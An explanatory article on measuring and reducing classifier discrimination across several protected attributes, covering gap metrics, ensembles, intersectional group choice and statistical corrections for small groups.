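# Combining classifiers to reduce discrimination across several protected attributes at once

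## Protected attributes, group gaps and ensembles

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, employers to decide whom to interview, and some US courts to estimate who will offend again. The program derives its rule from records of past cases with known outcomes, and if those records reflect unequal treatment, the rule can reproduce it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk-assessment program widely used in US courts, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer disputed the analysis. Research on the fairness of classifiers has grown sharply since.

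Protected attributes are characteristics, such as sex, race or age, on which decisions should not treat people unequally. Deleting them from the data does little good, because other features often predict them (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). Developers instead measure how decisions differ between groups, then adjust the training data, the training process or the finished decisions. Most such corrections target one attribute, although everyone has several. One way to handle several attributes together is an ensemble, a system that combines the outputs of more than one classifier, called its members.

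### Three measures of a gap

The measures in common use compare how often two groups receive the favourable outcome, meaning the decision a person wants, such as the loan or the interview. A group's selection rate (SR) is the share of its members who receive that outcome. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of its qualified members whom the classifier selects, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of its unqualified members whom the classifier selects. "Qualified" here means that the recorded outcome was the good one: the borrower repaid, or the defendant did not reoffend. With Ŷ = 1 for selection and Y = 1 for a qualified person, the rates of a group g are:

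SR = P(Ŷ = 1 | g)

TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | g, Y = 1)

FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | g, Y = 0)

A gap is the difference between groups in one of these rates, in percentage points. If 0 stands for the disadvantaged group and 1 for the advantaged one, the three measures are:

- Statistical parity difference: SPD = SR₀ − SR₁
- Equal opportunity difference: EOD = TPR₀ − TPR₁
- Average odds difference: AOD = ½ [(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (TPR₀ − TPR₁)]

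Statistical parity difference (SPD) and equal opportunity difference (EOD) can give very different results for the same decisions. Suppose a lender assesses 100 men and 100 women, and 50 in each group are qualified, meaning they would repay. The lender approves 45 qualified and 5 unqualified men, and 35 qualified and 15 unqualified women. Both groups have a selection rate of 50%, so SPD is zero. But the lender approves 90% of qualified men and only 70% of qualified women, so EOD is −20 percentage points.

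Hardt and colleagues object to equal selection rates because a lender can meet the standard by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also object that the standard can rule out perfect predictions. If 60% of men and 40% of women repay, a lender who predicted every repayment correctly would still have an SPD of −20 points. They propose equal true-positive rates ("equal opportunity"), or equality of both true-positive and false-positive rates ("equalized odds"), and a perfect predictor satisfies either. Both standards require knowing who was truly qualified. If the record of who was qualified is a past decision, such as a promotion, it may contain the bias that the standards are meant to address.

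AOD is meant to measure equalized odds in one number, but it can be zero even when equalized odds doesn't hold. In the lender's case, the false-positive rate is 30% for women and 10% for men. The differences in false-positive and true-positive rates have opposite signs, +20 and −20 points, so they average to zero. The documentation of AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, describes a value of zero as equality of odds, which this example contradicts. The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* warns about the problem. AIF360 also offers average odds error, which averages the absolute differences and gives 20 points here.

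None of these numbers shows whether the lender closed a gap by approving more women or fewer men. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined seven corrections on people grouped by more than one attribute, and found that they generally lowered all three rates for the most advantaged group and raised them for the two least advantaged.

### Three ways to combine classifiers

Most classifiers first compute a score, usually an estimated probability that the person is qualified, and then select everyone above a threshold. An ensemble can therefore combine its members' scores or their decisions, and the two methods can give different results. If three members, each with a threshold of 0.5, give an applicant scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, a majority vote rejects the applicant, but the average score is about 0.57, which passes the same threshold.

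Score averaging takes the mean, 0.57, and selects the applicant. Majority voting counts the members' decisions and rejects the applicant, because two of the three are rejections. A random mixture picks one member for each decision, with fixed probabilities. If the probabilities are equal, this applicant has a one-in-three chance of being selected.

The *VotingClassifier* documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, calls score averaging "soft" voting and majority voting "hard" voting. It recommends soft voting when the members are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. Scikit-learn's *Ensembles* also describes a weighted version, which multiplies each member's probabilities by a chosen weight before averaging.

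Random mixtures of classifiers can give two identical applicants different answers. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) still uses them because they can reach better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than single classifiers. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) points out that a single fixed classifier also treats similar people inconsistently, since those just on either side of its boundary get completely different outcomes. Under a random mixture of classifiers with different boundaries, these people differ only in their chances of each outcome.

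In any group, the expected selection rate of a random mixture of classifiers is the weighted average of the individual classifiers' rates. Score averaging and majority voting don't follow this rule, because their results depend on which individuals the classifiers agree about.

### Four groups and four classifiers

A single-attribute group is everyone who shares one value of one protected attribute, such as all women. An intersectional group is everyone who shares a combination of values, such as non-white women. The table shows a hypothetical example with four intersectional groups of 100 people each and four classifiers, A to D, that each select 200 of the 400 people. It gives the number selected from each group, which is also the selection rate in percent, and the resulting gaps. The worst-case gap is the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated of the groups compared, which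 here are the four intersectional groups.

| Classifier | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Half A, half B | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

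Classifier A selects 120 of the 200 men and 80 of the 200 women, a gap of 20 points by sex, but it selects 100 people of each race. Classifier B has a gap by race but not by sex. Classifier C selects 100 of the 200 people of each sex and 100 of the 200 people of each race, so an audit by sex or race alone would show no gap. But it selects 60% of white men and non-white women, and only 40% of white women and non-white men.

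D has the same property with the groups swapped. It is a mild form of an example from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in which a hypothetical classifier selects all black men and all white women and nobody else. Men and women each have a selection rate of 50%, as do black and white people, but black women have a rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data, so fairness gerrymandering need not be deliberate.

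The measured gap depends on which intersectional groups are compared. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the comparison with white men, who have both advantages, and non-white women, who have neither. For C and D, that comparison gives a gap of zero. The paper's formula is safer than its illustration because it subtracts the lowest rate from the highest across all the intersectional groups, which gives the 20-point gap.

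The half-and-half mixture of A and B halves each classifier's gap, leaving 10 points by sex and 10 by race. The worst-case gap stays at 20 points because both classifiers select 60 white men and 40 non-white women, and changing the mixing probabilities cannot change a rate on which the classifiers agree.

### Correcting one attribute at a time

*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested whether correcting for one protected attribute, such as sex, widens the gap on another, such as race. The study covered 11 correction methods, five datasets and four types of model (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks). The datasets cover income, reoffending, credit default and two years of a US medical survey, and each records sex and either race or age. The researchers repeated every experiment 20 times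 with a fresh random split of the data. They counted each combination of dataset, corrected attribute, model type and measure (SPD, EOD or AOD) as one scenario, which makes 120 scenarios per method.

The gap on the left-out attribute widened in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. A correction with no systematic effect on that attribute would still widen its gap in roughly half of all scenarios by chance. Fair-SMOTE, reject option classification and the Meta Fair Classifier also raise the average, since they widened the gap in 82% to 88% of scenarios, while the other eight methods averaged 47%. The share of scenarios where the widening was both statistically significant and large is a better measure of harm. It was 29.1% overall, more than 60% for each of those three methods, and about 15% for the rest, so the harm is real but depends heavily on the method.

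Chen and colleagues offer reasons why methods that improve fairness on one attribute can reduce it on another. Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic examples to the training data until it is balanced on the chosen attribute, which can unbalance it on another. The Meta Fair Classifier includes fairness on the chosen attribute in its training objective, which may conflict with fairness on the other attributes.

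Reject option classification adjusts predictions after the model has made them. Near the threshold, where the model is least certain, it gives the favourable outcome to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to the advantaged group. White women and non-white men tend to sit near the threshold, since each group has one advantage and one disadvantage. In the mixture of A and B, the selection rates are 60 for white men, 50 for white women, 50 for non-white men and 40 for non-white women. Correcting this mixture for sex selects ten more white women and ten fewer non-white men, which changes the rates to 60, 60, 40 and 40, the same as classifier B's. This closes the 10-point gap by sex but doubles the gap by race to 20 points.

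The harm depends on the data as well as the method. If the same people always had the advantage on both attributes, correcting one would correct both. Chen and colleagues therefore expected less harm where two attributes are more positively correlated. They compared ten tasks, each correcting one attribute of one dataset, and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between how positively the attributes are correlated and how often the harm occurs.

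| Dataset | Attributes | Correlation between them | Correcting sex widened the other gap | Correcting the other widened the gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | sex, race | 0.101 | 44.7% | 56.8% |
| Compas (reoffending) | sex, race | 0.068 | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| Mep15 (medical care) | sex, race | −0.015 | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| Mep16 (medical care) | sex, race | −0.016 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Default (credit) | sex, age | −0.069 | 84.1% | 76.5% |

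The direction fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is thin. The five datasets give only five correlations, all close to zero. The two medical datasets have nearly the same correlation but quite different rates of harm. Default, at the negative end of the range, is also the only dataset with age instead of race. Some support comes from a 2025 comparison of corrections in healthcare by Dang and colleagues, cited in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026). Dang and colleagues found that the side effect depends on the method and, above all, on how the attributes correlate.

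Even a strong positive correlation would not protect everyone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a "debiasing paradox" with an example about pay. Being a woman and caring for children can each lower a salary, and the two often go together. Correcting for sex alone may then disadvantage men who care for children and women who do not.

Later work on the same five datasets gives further evidence that the effect on the left-out attribute depends on the method. Xiao and colleagues measured the average relative change in that attribute's gaps, whereas Chen and colleagues had counted scenarios. Fair-SMOTE raised the left-out SPD by 97%, and FairGenerate, a newer method that also synthesises training data, raised it by 110%. Five other methods changed the left-out gaps by less than 4% on every measure. An average near zero can result from increases in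 some scenarios and decreases in others, so these results are compatible with the earlier counts. But they suggest that large increases in the left-out attribute's gaps are avoidable.

Something similar happens in language models. Paraschou and colleagues trained three models from 2023 and 2024 to avoid gender stereotypes in multiple-choice questions, then tested them on nine attributes. Accuracy rose on every attribute overall, but on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, accuracy about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that corrections aimed at racial bias lowered models' average overall utility score on the topic of professions by 3.2 points. These results parallel the evidence on classifiers but add little weight to it, because neither is a gap in selection rates.

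Chen and colleagues argue against the obvious remedy of correcting for one attribute and then the other, and they treated both at once when they later compared methods on intersectional groups. Reweighting, for example, gives some training cases more influence than others, and new weights chosen for race can undo the weights already chosen for sex.

The argument does not apply to every method. Xiao and colleagues propose changing only the recorded attribute of some people in the training data, from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one, until the attribute no longer correlates with the favourable label. After a correction for sex, a second one for race changes neither the recorded sex nor the labels, so the correlation between sex and the label stays at zero. Applied in sequence, the method cut the worst-case gap in selection rates between intersectional groups by 50.3% on average.

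## Deciding which groups to compare

A developer can only close gaps between groups that someone has chosen to compare. The developer can compare groups on each protected attribute separately, compare every combination of values, search a large family of subgroups described by simple rules, or merge several attributes into one. The choice can change whether a classifier appears fair. Classifier C had no gap by sex or race, but it had a 20-point gap between intersectional groups.

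### Single attributes and combinations

Comparing groups on one attribute at a time keeps the groups few and large. Five attributes with two values each give ten groups, and everyone belongs to five of them. If the developer compares combinations of attributes instead, everyone belongs to exactly one group, and multiplying the number of values for each attribute gives the number of groups. Five two-valued attributes give 32 groups. Six categories of race, five age bands and three two-valued attributes give 240, so a test set of 10,000 people would average about 42 people per group.

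The main argument for comparing combinations of attributes is that equality across them guarantees equality on each attribute, while the reverse does not hold, as Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) note in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*. The selection rate of women, for example, is a weighted average of the rates of white and non-white women, so if every intersectional group has a rate between 45% and 50%, every single-attribute group does too. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) accordingly ask that people have similar chances of an outcome whatever their combination of attributes.

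The best-known evidence for comparing combinations of attributes is *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify the gender of a face in a photograph, and compared the errors by skin type and sex together. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, reports the lowest and highest error rates among the three programs. The table uses Kong's figures, except that the highest rate for lighter-skinned men is 0.8%, from the abstract of *Gender Shades*, instead of Kong's 0.3%.

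| Group | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% |

The highest error rates for lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men add up to 19.1%, less than the lowest rate for darker-skinned women. So in every program, the error rate for darker-skinned women was more than the sum of a penalty for sex and a penalty for skin type. An audit by sex or skin type alone would have found a gap here, unlike with classifier C, but it would have averaged the worst-served group with a better-served one. These figures describe products from 2018. According to a survey summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, companies pulled such systems back after public criticism.

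### When single-attribute gaps limit the intersectional gap

Small gaps on single attributes do not by themselves guarantee a small gap between combinations. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, worked out what else a developer would need to know. They measure a gap as the logarithm of a ratio. For groups g and h and a decision y (selection or rejection), it is:

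u = | log [ P(Ŷ = y | g) / P(Ŷ = y | h) ] |

Their exact result requires the attributes to be statistically independent, both in the population and among the people who receive each decision. Under these conditions, the largest gap between combinations of attribute values is the sum of the largest gaps on each attribute, for whichever decision gives the larger sum.

Adding the logarithms of ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so moderate gaps can compound. Suppose four groups of equal size have selection rates of 60% for white men, 48% for white women, 50% for non-white men and 40% for non-white women. The rate for women is 0.80 times the rate for men, and the rate for non-white people is 0.83 times the rate for white people. But the rate for non-white women is 0.67 times the rate for white men, which is the product of those two ratios. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline on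 hiring, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An employer with these rates would pass when compared by sex alone or by race alone, but would fail when non-white women are compared with white men.

Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data almost never meet both conditions. The conditions are especially restrictive for yes-or-no decisions, because they can hold exactly only if at most one attribute has a gap. In the example above, sex and race are independent among the people selected but not quite among those rejected. Classifier C is much further from the conditions. Sex and race are independent among its 400 applicants, but 120 of the 200 people it selects are white men or non-white women. The single-attribute gaps add up to zero, but white men have 1.5 times the selection rate of white women.

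When the conditions fail, a weaker guarantee is still available. If a developer draws a decision at random and then two people who received it, the gap between their groups satisfies the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ:

u ≤ (sum of single-attribute gaps) + 2√2 · s / √δ

Here s measures how far the attributes are from independence, and is zero when both conditions hold. For classifier C with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.78, which would allow one group's rate to be almost six times another's. The true maximum ratio is 1.5, so the bound is valid but too loose to be of much use.

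Molina and Loiseau also found their bounds loose on data from the 1990 US census, which cover about 2.5 million people. They trained a model to predict poverty and compared groups defined by sets of eight attributes. The plain sum of single-attribute gaps came reasonably close to the true intersectional gap on average, but it carries no guarantee, and on their synthetic data it was close to zero whatever the true gap was. They got better estimates by measuring some combinations directly, for example treating sex and race as one four-valued attribute, and adding up the gaps across these blocks of attributes. This is a reasonable compromise when there is too little data to measure every combination.

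### Subgroups described by simple rules

Kearns and colleagues let the developer specify a family of subgroups instead of a list. Each member of the family is a rule, g, that uses only protected attributes to determine whether a person is in the group. A classifier is fair in their sense if, for every rule in the family,

P(g) × | P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g) | ≤ γ

The first factor is the group's share of the population, the second is the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. A parallel definition uses false-positive rates.

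The family might contain every group defined by one or more attributes. With five two-valued attributes, a rule can require either value of each attribute or ignore it, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 groups. They include the 10 single-attribute groups, the 32 full combinations and groups defined by two to four attributes, such as non-white women of any age. A wider family uses linear rules, which add up points. For example, a rule might give one point each for being a woman, being non-white and having a disability, and include everyone with at least two.

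Kearns and colleagues defined groups by applying linear rules to 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. This produces too many groups to check each one, so they trained a second model to find the group with the largest violation. Their algorithm for training fair classifiers uses the same search. They proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can always find such a group. In practice, ordinary learning methods often succeed.

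The family can't include every conceivable subgroup. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified, so none could meet a standard that counted this group. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prefer combinations to linear rules, because a combination picks out one group that people can recognise, while a linear rule may join parts of several. Combinations are also a subset of linear rules, so they constrain the classifier less. However, they require the developer to divide age and other continuous attributes into bands.

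Weighting by size makes the definition easier to check on limited data, but it protects minorities less, as Molina and Loiseau object. With classifier C, each intersectional group makes up a quarter of the applicants and has a rate 10 percentage points from the overall rate, so its violation is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. If a lender selects half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, the violation is only 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. Under a tolerance of 0.01, the lender's decisions would therefore pass and classifier C would fail.

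### Merging attributes with OR or AND

Many corrections can handle only one attribute with two values. *The more the merrier*, a study of credit scoring by Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), merges two attributes into one. Under OR, a person counts as disadvantaged if they have at least one of the two disadvantages; under AND, only if they have both; and under XOR, only if they have exactly one. Each version hides some gaps between the four groups that the original attributes define. The table shows hypothetical selection rates, in percent, for these groups, assuming they are equal in size. In every row, the two groups defined by the merged attribute have the same selection rate.

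| Merged attribute | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 50 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| AND | 70 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| XOR | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

In the OR row, for example, the three disadvantaged groups average 50%, the same as white men, even though non-white women have a rate of 30%.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data and the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, treating being young and being a woman as the two disadvantages. OR classed 39% of the applicants as disadvantaged, XOR 29% and AND 11%. In the simulations, applying reject option classification to a merged attribute instead of a single one barely reduced accuracy with OR, but reduced it by about 12% with XOR and nearly 25% with AND. On the German data, OR also gave the most consistent accuracy across methods.

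The study measured fairness on one original attribute throughout, which in the German data was age. Its results therefore do not show that merging helps the groups it joins. In the German data, for example, we do not know how merging affected the gap between men and women, or how it affected young women. A merged attribute may still be a convenient input to a one-attribute correction, but an audit needs to compare the original groups.

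### How to judge small groups

Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that intersectional groups tend to be small, which makes it hard to verify that a classifier treats them fairly. For example, a group of three people can only have a selection rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it cannot match an overall rate of 50% however fair the lender is. Weighting each group's disparity by its size avoids such false alarms, but only by allowing worse treatment of smaller groups.

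Himmelreich and colleagues sketch a solution that uses hypothesis tests to estimate whether chance could plausibly explain a gap. But a test can also allow worse treatment of small groups if the developer accepts every gap that isn't statistically significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* points out that for any group size, there is a smallest gap that the data can reveal. In a group of three, even a very large gap may be due to chance.

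Molina and Loiseau consider relaxing the standard. They suggest that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in 1,000 might still count as fair to an extent, and that the decision maker may be able to compensate the few people affected. In their bound, δ sets the share of comparisons that may exceed the limit, which at least makes the exception explicit. But the people affected may all come from the same minority, and a group may be rare in the data because of past discrimination.

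Deciding which groups to compare is hardest when every group must either pass or fail. A developer can add a third verdict, "not enough data", for groups with too little data to show whether the classifier discriminates against them. This verdict doesn't protect anyone by itself, but it shows the developer where to collect more data. For groups that are rare in the whole population, even further collection may not provide enough.

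### Which groups belong on the list

Kong raises a separate dilemma about how finely to divide people into groups. Thirty binary attributes would give more than a billion combinations, most of them empty. If the developer keeps dividing until every group contains one person, a fixed classifier could equalise the groups' selection rates only by selecting everyone or nobody. Kong argues that if the developer stops earlier, the stopping point is arbitrary and the audit repeats the fairness gerrymandering it was meant to prevent.

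Kearns and colleagues consider only subgroups large enough for reliable statistics. Kong objects that this excludes groups that are rare in the data because of the oppression they face. Another proposal is to use only legally protected attributes. Kong accepts that this could put an end to splitting groups into ever smaller ones, but points out that sexual orientation and gender identity were slow to gain legal protection. Sometimes the data lack the relevant category altogether. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary researcher, who describes airport body scanners that require the operator to choose "male" or "female". Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for non-binary travellers from data that do not record them.

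The dilemma shows that statistics cannot settle which groups to compare, but the choice need not be arbitrary. Kong's example of a hiring algorithm suggests a way to choose. Few of the company's past Asian women employees were promoted, and few of its Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees were. Kong asks whether the men's record might be a coincidence while the women's reflects discrimination. Evidence on that question could be a reason to include one group before the other. The judgement is political, as Kong insists, but people can examine and dispute the reasons for it.

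### Equal rates and oppression

Kong's broader objection is that equal rates across combinations miss the point of intersectionality. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term, and theorists use it to analyse how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression reinforce each other. In Kong's view, computer scientists have reduced it to splitting people into finer categories. The face-analysis programs did worst on darker-skinned women partly because the image collections contained few of them. Kong traces that shortage to the habits of the workers who gathered the images, their low pay and weak position, and the lack of Black women among engineers. Equalising the error rates would not change these conditions. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of research on intersectionality in AI fairness, raises the same concern.

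Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, where Black women are severely underrepresented. If the programme admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, which reproduces the imbalance. Kong argues that fairness may require admitting two or all three of the Black women.

Kong anticipates the objection that ending oppression is beyond the scope of research on algorithms. Kong agrees that computer scientists are not solely responsible for ending it, but asks them to work with affected communities and to question what a system is for, such as whether a score that predicts reoffending should be used for punishment or rehabilitation. Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small groups is an inadequacy of the technical approach, but still see merit in evaluating every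 group that the data allow.

The objection is strongest against the claim that equal rates are sufficient for fairness, and much weaker against measuring the rates. Buolamwini and Gebru found the failure on darker-skinned women by comparing combinations, and a programme that wanted to admit a higher share of Black women would also need to know its current rates. Kong calls equalising rates across combinations a step forward, but only towards fairness in a weak sense.

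### Choosing before seeing the results

Developers should write down which groups they will compare before they calculate gaps. Otherwise they can pick the grouping that makes a classifier look best, such as comparing by sex and by race separately for classifier C. Another study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats the choice of identities as part of data collection. This is sensible because nobody can later compare groups that the data do not distinguish.

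The record should justify each attribute by legal protection, evidence of discrimination in similar decisions, or concerns raised by the people affected. It should also name relevant attributes missing from the data. Attributes that could plausibly disadvantage people in combination should be fully combined, and the rest can be checked separately. A lender might combine two sexes, four racial categories and three age bands into 24 groups, and check disability separately because few applicants report a disability. With 12,000 past applicants, the 24 groups would average 500 people each, though some would be much smaller.

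For those smaller groups, the lender can set a minimum size and the order in which to merge categories, such as neighbouring age bands before racial categories. Groups still below the minimum after merging stay in the results, marked "not enough data". The lender can then search rule-based subgroups for problems that the list missed, provided it checks any findings on fresh data.

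## Measuring gaps in small groups

A lender measures each group's rate on a sample of past applicants, so the measured rate differs somewhat by chance from the true rate, which is the rate that an unlimited number of similar applicants would show. The worst-case gap is the difference between the highest and lowest measured rates. The highest tends to be an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate, so the measured gap is too large on average, even when the classifier treats every group the same.

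### Gaps that arise by chance

The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the chance error in a measured rate. For a true rate p and a group of n people, it is:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a group of 100 people with a true selection rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 5 percentage points. If every group has this size and true rate, and the errors are roughly normal, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured rates is 2.06 standard errors for 4 groups and 3.53 for 16. These are gaps of about 10 and 18 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. In practice, having more groups usually means fewer people in each. The last column of the table shows what happens if the lender divides the same 400 applicants into more groups.

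| Number of groups | Expected worst-case gap, 100 people per group | Expected worst-case gap, 400 people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 16 | 18 | 35 |

True-positive rates are harder to measure than selection rates because they are calculated only from the qualified people in a group. If a group of 100 contains 25 qualified people and the true-positive rate is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 points, so the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 64% and 96%. The difference between the measured rates of two such groups has a standard error of about 11 points.

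In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six common ways to summarise differences between groups, including the worst-case gap. They divided 5,000 simulated people into equal-sized groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. All six summaries overestimated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer could therefore conclude that a classifier is less fair across languages than across age bands merely because the data contain more languages. The developer might also give up accuracy to close a gap that does not exist.

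### Subtracting the expected error

There is no simple formula for the upward bias of the worst-case gap, but there is one for the variance of the groups' rates. Lum and colleagues therefore use the variance, and subtract the average squared standard error:

V = 1/(K − 1) · Σ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² − 1/K · Σ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ

Here K is the number of groups, Yₖ is the measured rate of group k, nₖ is its size, and Ȳ is the mean of the measured rates. Suppose four groups of 100 people have measured rates of 45%, 48%, 52% and 55%. Their variance is 19.3 squared points, and the average squared standard error is 24.9. V, the first minus the second, is negative and is treated as zero, so chance can explain the whole 10-point gap. For classifier C, with rates of 60%, 40%, 40% and 60%, the variance is 133.3 and the average squared standard error is only 24. V is then 109.3, which corresponds to a standard deviation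 of about 10 points between the groups.

The correction assumes that the people in the data are independent and that the estimated standard errors are accurate. The second assumption fails in very small groups. For example, if a classifier selects nobody from a group of three, the formula gives that group a standard error of zero. Setting negative values to zero brings back a little of the upward bias. V measures the overall spread of the rates, not which group is worst off.

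Confidence intervals for V are often calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates V for each one. Each redraw adds a second round of chance error, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much from each recalculated V. They tested this on 100 simulated groups averaging 50 people. When all groups had the same true rate, 95% intervals with only the first correction never contained the true variance, while intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time. When the true rates differed, intervals contained the true variance 60–68% of the time with one correction and 93–95% with both.

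The choice of method can change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult income data and compared its true-positive rates by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in these rates excluded zero, but the doubly corrected intervals included it. The data therefore do not establish whether the true-positive rates differ.

### Borrowing information from other groups

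Another approach is to improve the estimate for each group with information from the others. The empirical Bayes method moves every measured rate towards the average, and moves the least certain rates furthest:

estimate = m + τ² / (τ² + SEₖ²) · (Yₖ − m)

The method uses the data to estimate the average rate, m, and the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, τ. Suppose m is 50%, τ is 5 points and a group has a measured rate of 30%. If the standard error is 5 points, as in a group of about 100, the group's estimated rate is 40%. If the standard error is 10 points, as in a group of about 25, the estimated rate is 46%.

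The method assumes that the groups' true rates are scattered around a common average. This assumption makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it can hide disparities in the groups that an audit most needs to find. If the classifier's true selection rate for a group of 25 is only 30%, the method removes most of the gap from the results.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, let the estimate depend on the group's attributes. The estimate for older Hispanic women can then draw on the results for other older people, other Hispanic people and other women. The model is:

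estimate = θ₀ + θ · φₖ

The list φₖ contains the group's value on each attribute and an indicator for its exact combination of values. It can also contain relevant averages, such as the number of previous hospital visits. The method chooses the coefficients θ to minimise:

Σ (θ₀ + θ · φₖ − Yₖ)² / SEₖ² + λ Σ |θⱼ|

The first part keeps the estimates close to the measured rates, especially where the standard error is small. The second part penalises every effect the model uses. If λ is zero, the estimates equal the measured rates, and if λ is very large, all groups get the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues set λ by repeatedly fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The method works best if a few effects explain most of the differences between groups, but the indicator for the exact combination of attributes lets a group's estimate depart from that pattern when its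 data are strong enough.

Herlihy and colleagues treated almost 74,000 US hospital admissions of diabetes patients as the full population and drew samples of 5,000 from them. Race, age and sex defined 32 groups. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 people in the sample, and only six people were Hispanic women over 80. Across 20 samples, structured regression and two simpler methods, one of them empirical Bayes, gave much more accurate estimates than the measured rates. The improvement was largest in groups of up to 25 people. The confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true values about as often as they should.

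Even so, the intervals for the false-negative rate, which is 100% minus the true-positive rate, were too wide to show whether the groups differed. Herlihy and colleagues warn against treating such a result as evidence of equal performance.

They also show why it matters to count people, not records. Their second dataset, from 2020, contains the errors of five commercial speech-recognition programs on 4,282 recordings of only 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, race and sex together appeared to have an effect beyond their separate effects, but the evidence for it disappeared when they averaged each speaker's errors first. A lender whose data include several applications per person faces the same problem.

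Foulds and colleagues use a cruder form of smoothing in differential fairness, their measure based on ratios of rates, which becomes infinite if one group has a rate of zero. In effect, they add a number α of imaginary selected people, and the same number of imaginary rejected people, to every group:

smoothed rate = (selected + α) / (n + 2α)

With α = 1, a group of three people with none selected gets a rate of 20% instead of zero. The adjustment pulls the rates of small groups towards 50%, whatever the rates of the other groups. Němeček and colleagues object that α determines the result when there are many protected attributes, because most combinations of attributes are then nearly empty and the imaginary people outnumber the real ones.

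### Intervals and tests for many groups

A developer can also test whether chance could explain the measured gaps, without adjusting them. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare each group's selection rate with that of everyone else. They count the selected and rejected people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the normal approximation and treat a difference as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

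A Bayesian calculation handles smaller counts. It first treats every possible set of the four proportions as equally likely, updates this assumption with the counts, and then draws many plausible sets of proportions. Each set gives a difference, and the difference is significant if the middle 95% of these values excludes zero.

The test can detect little in a small group. If a classifier rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least nine rejections for a significant result. If it rejects 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 35 people for a significant result, even if everyone in the group is rejected.

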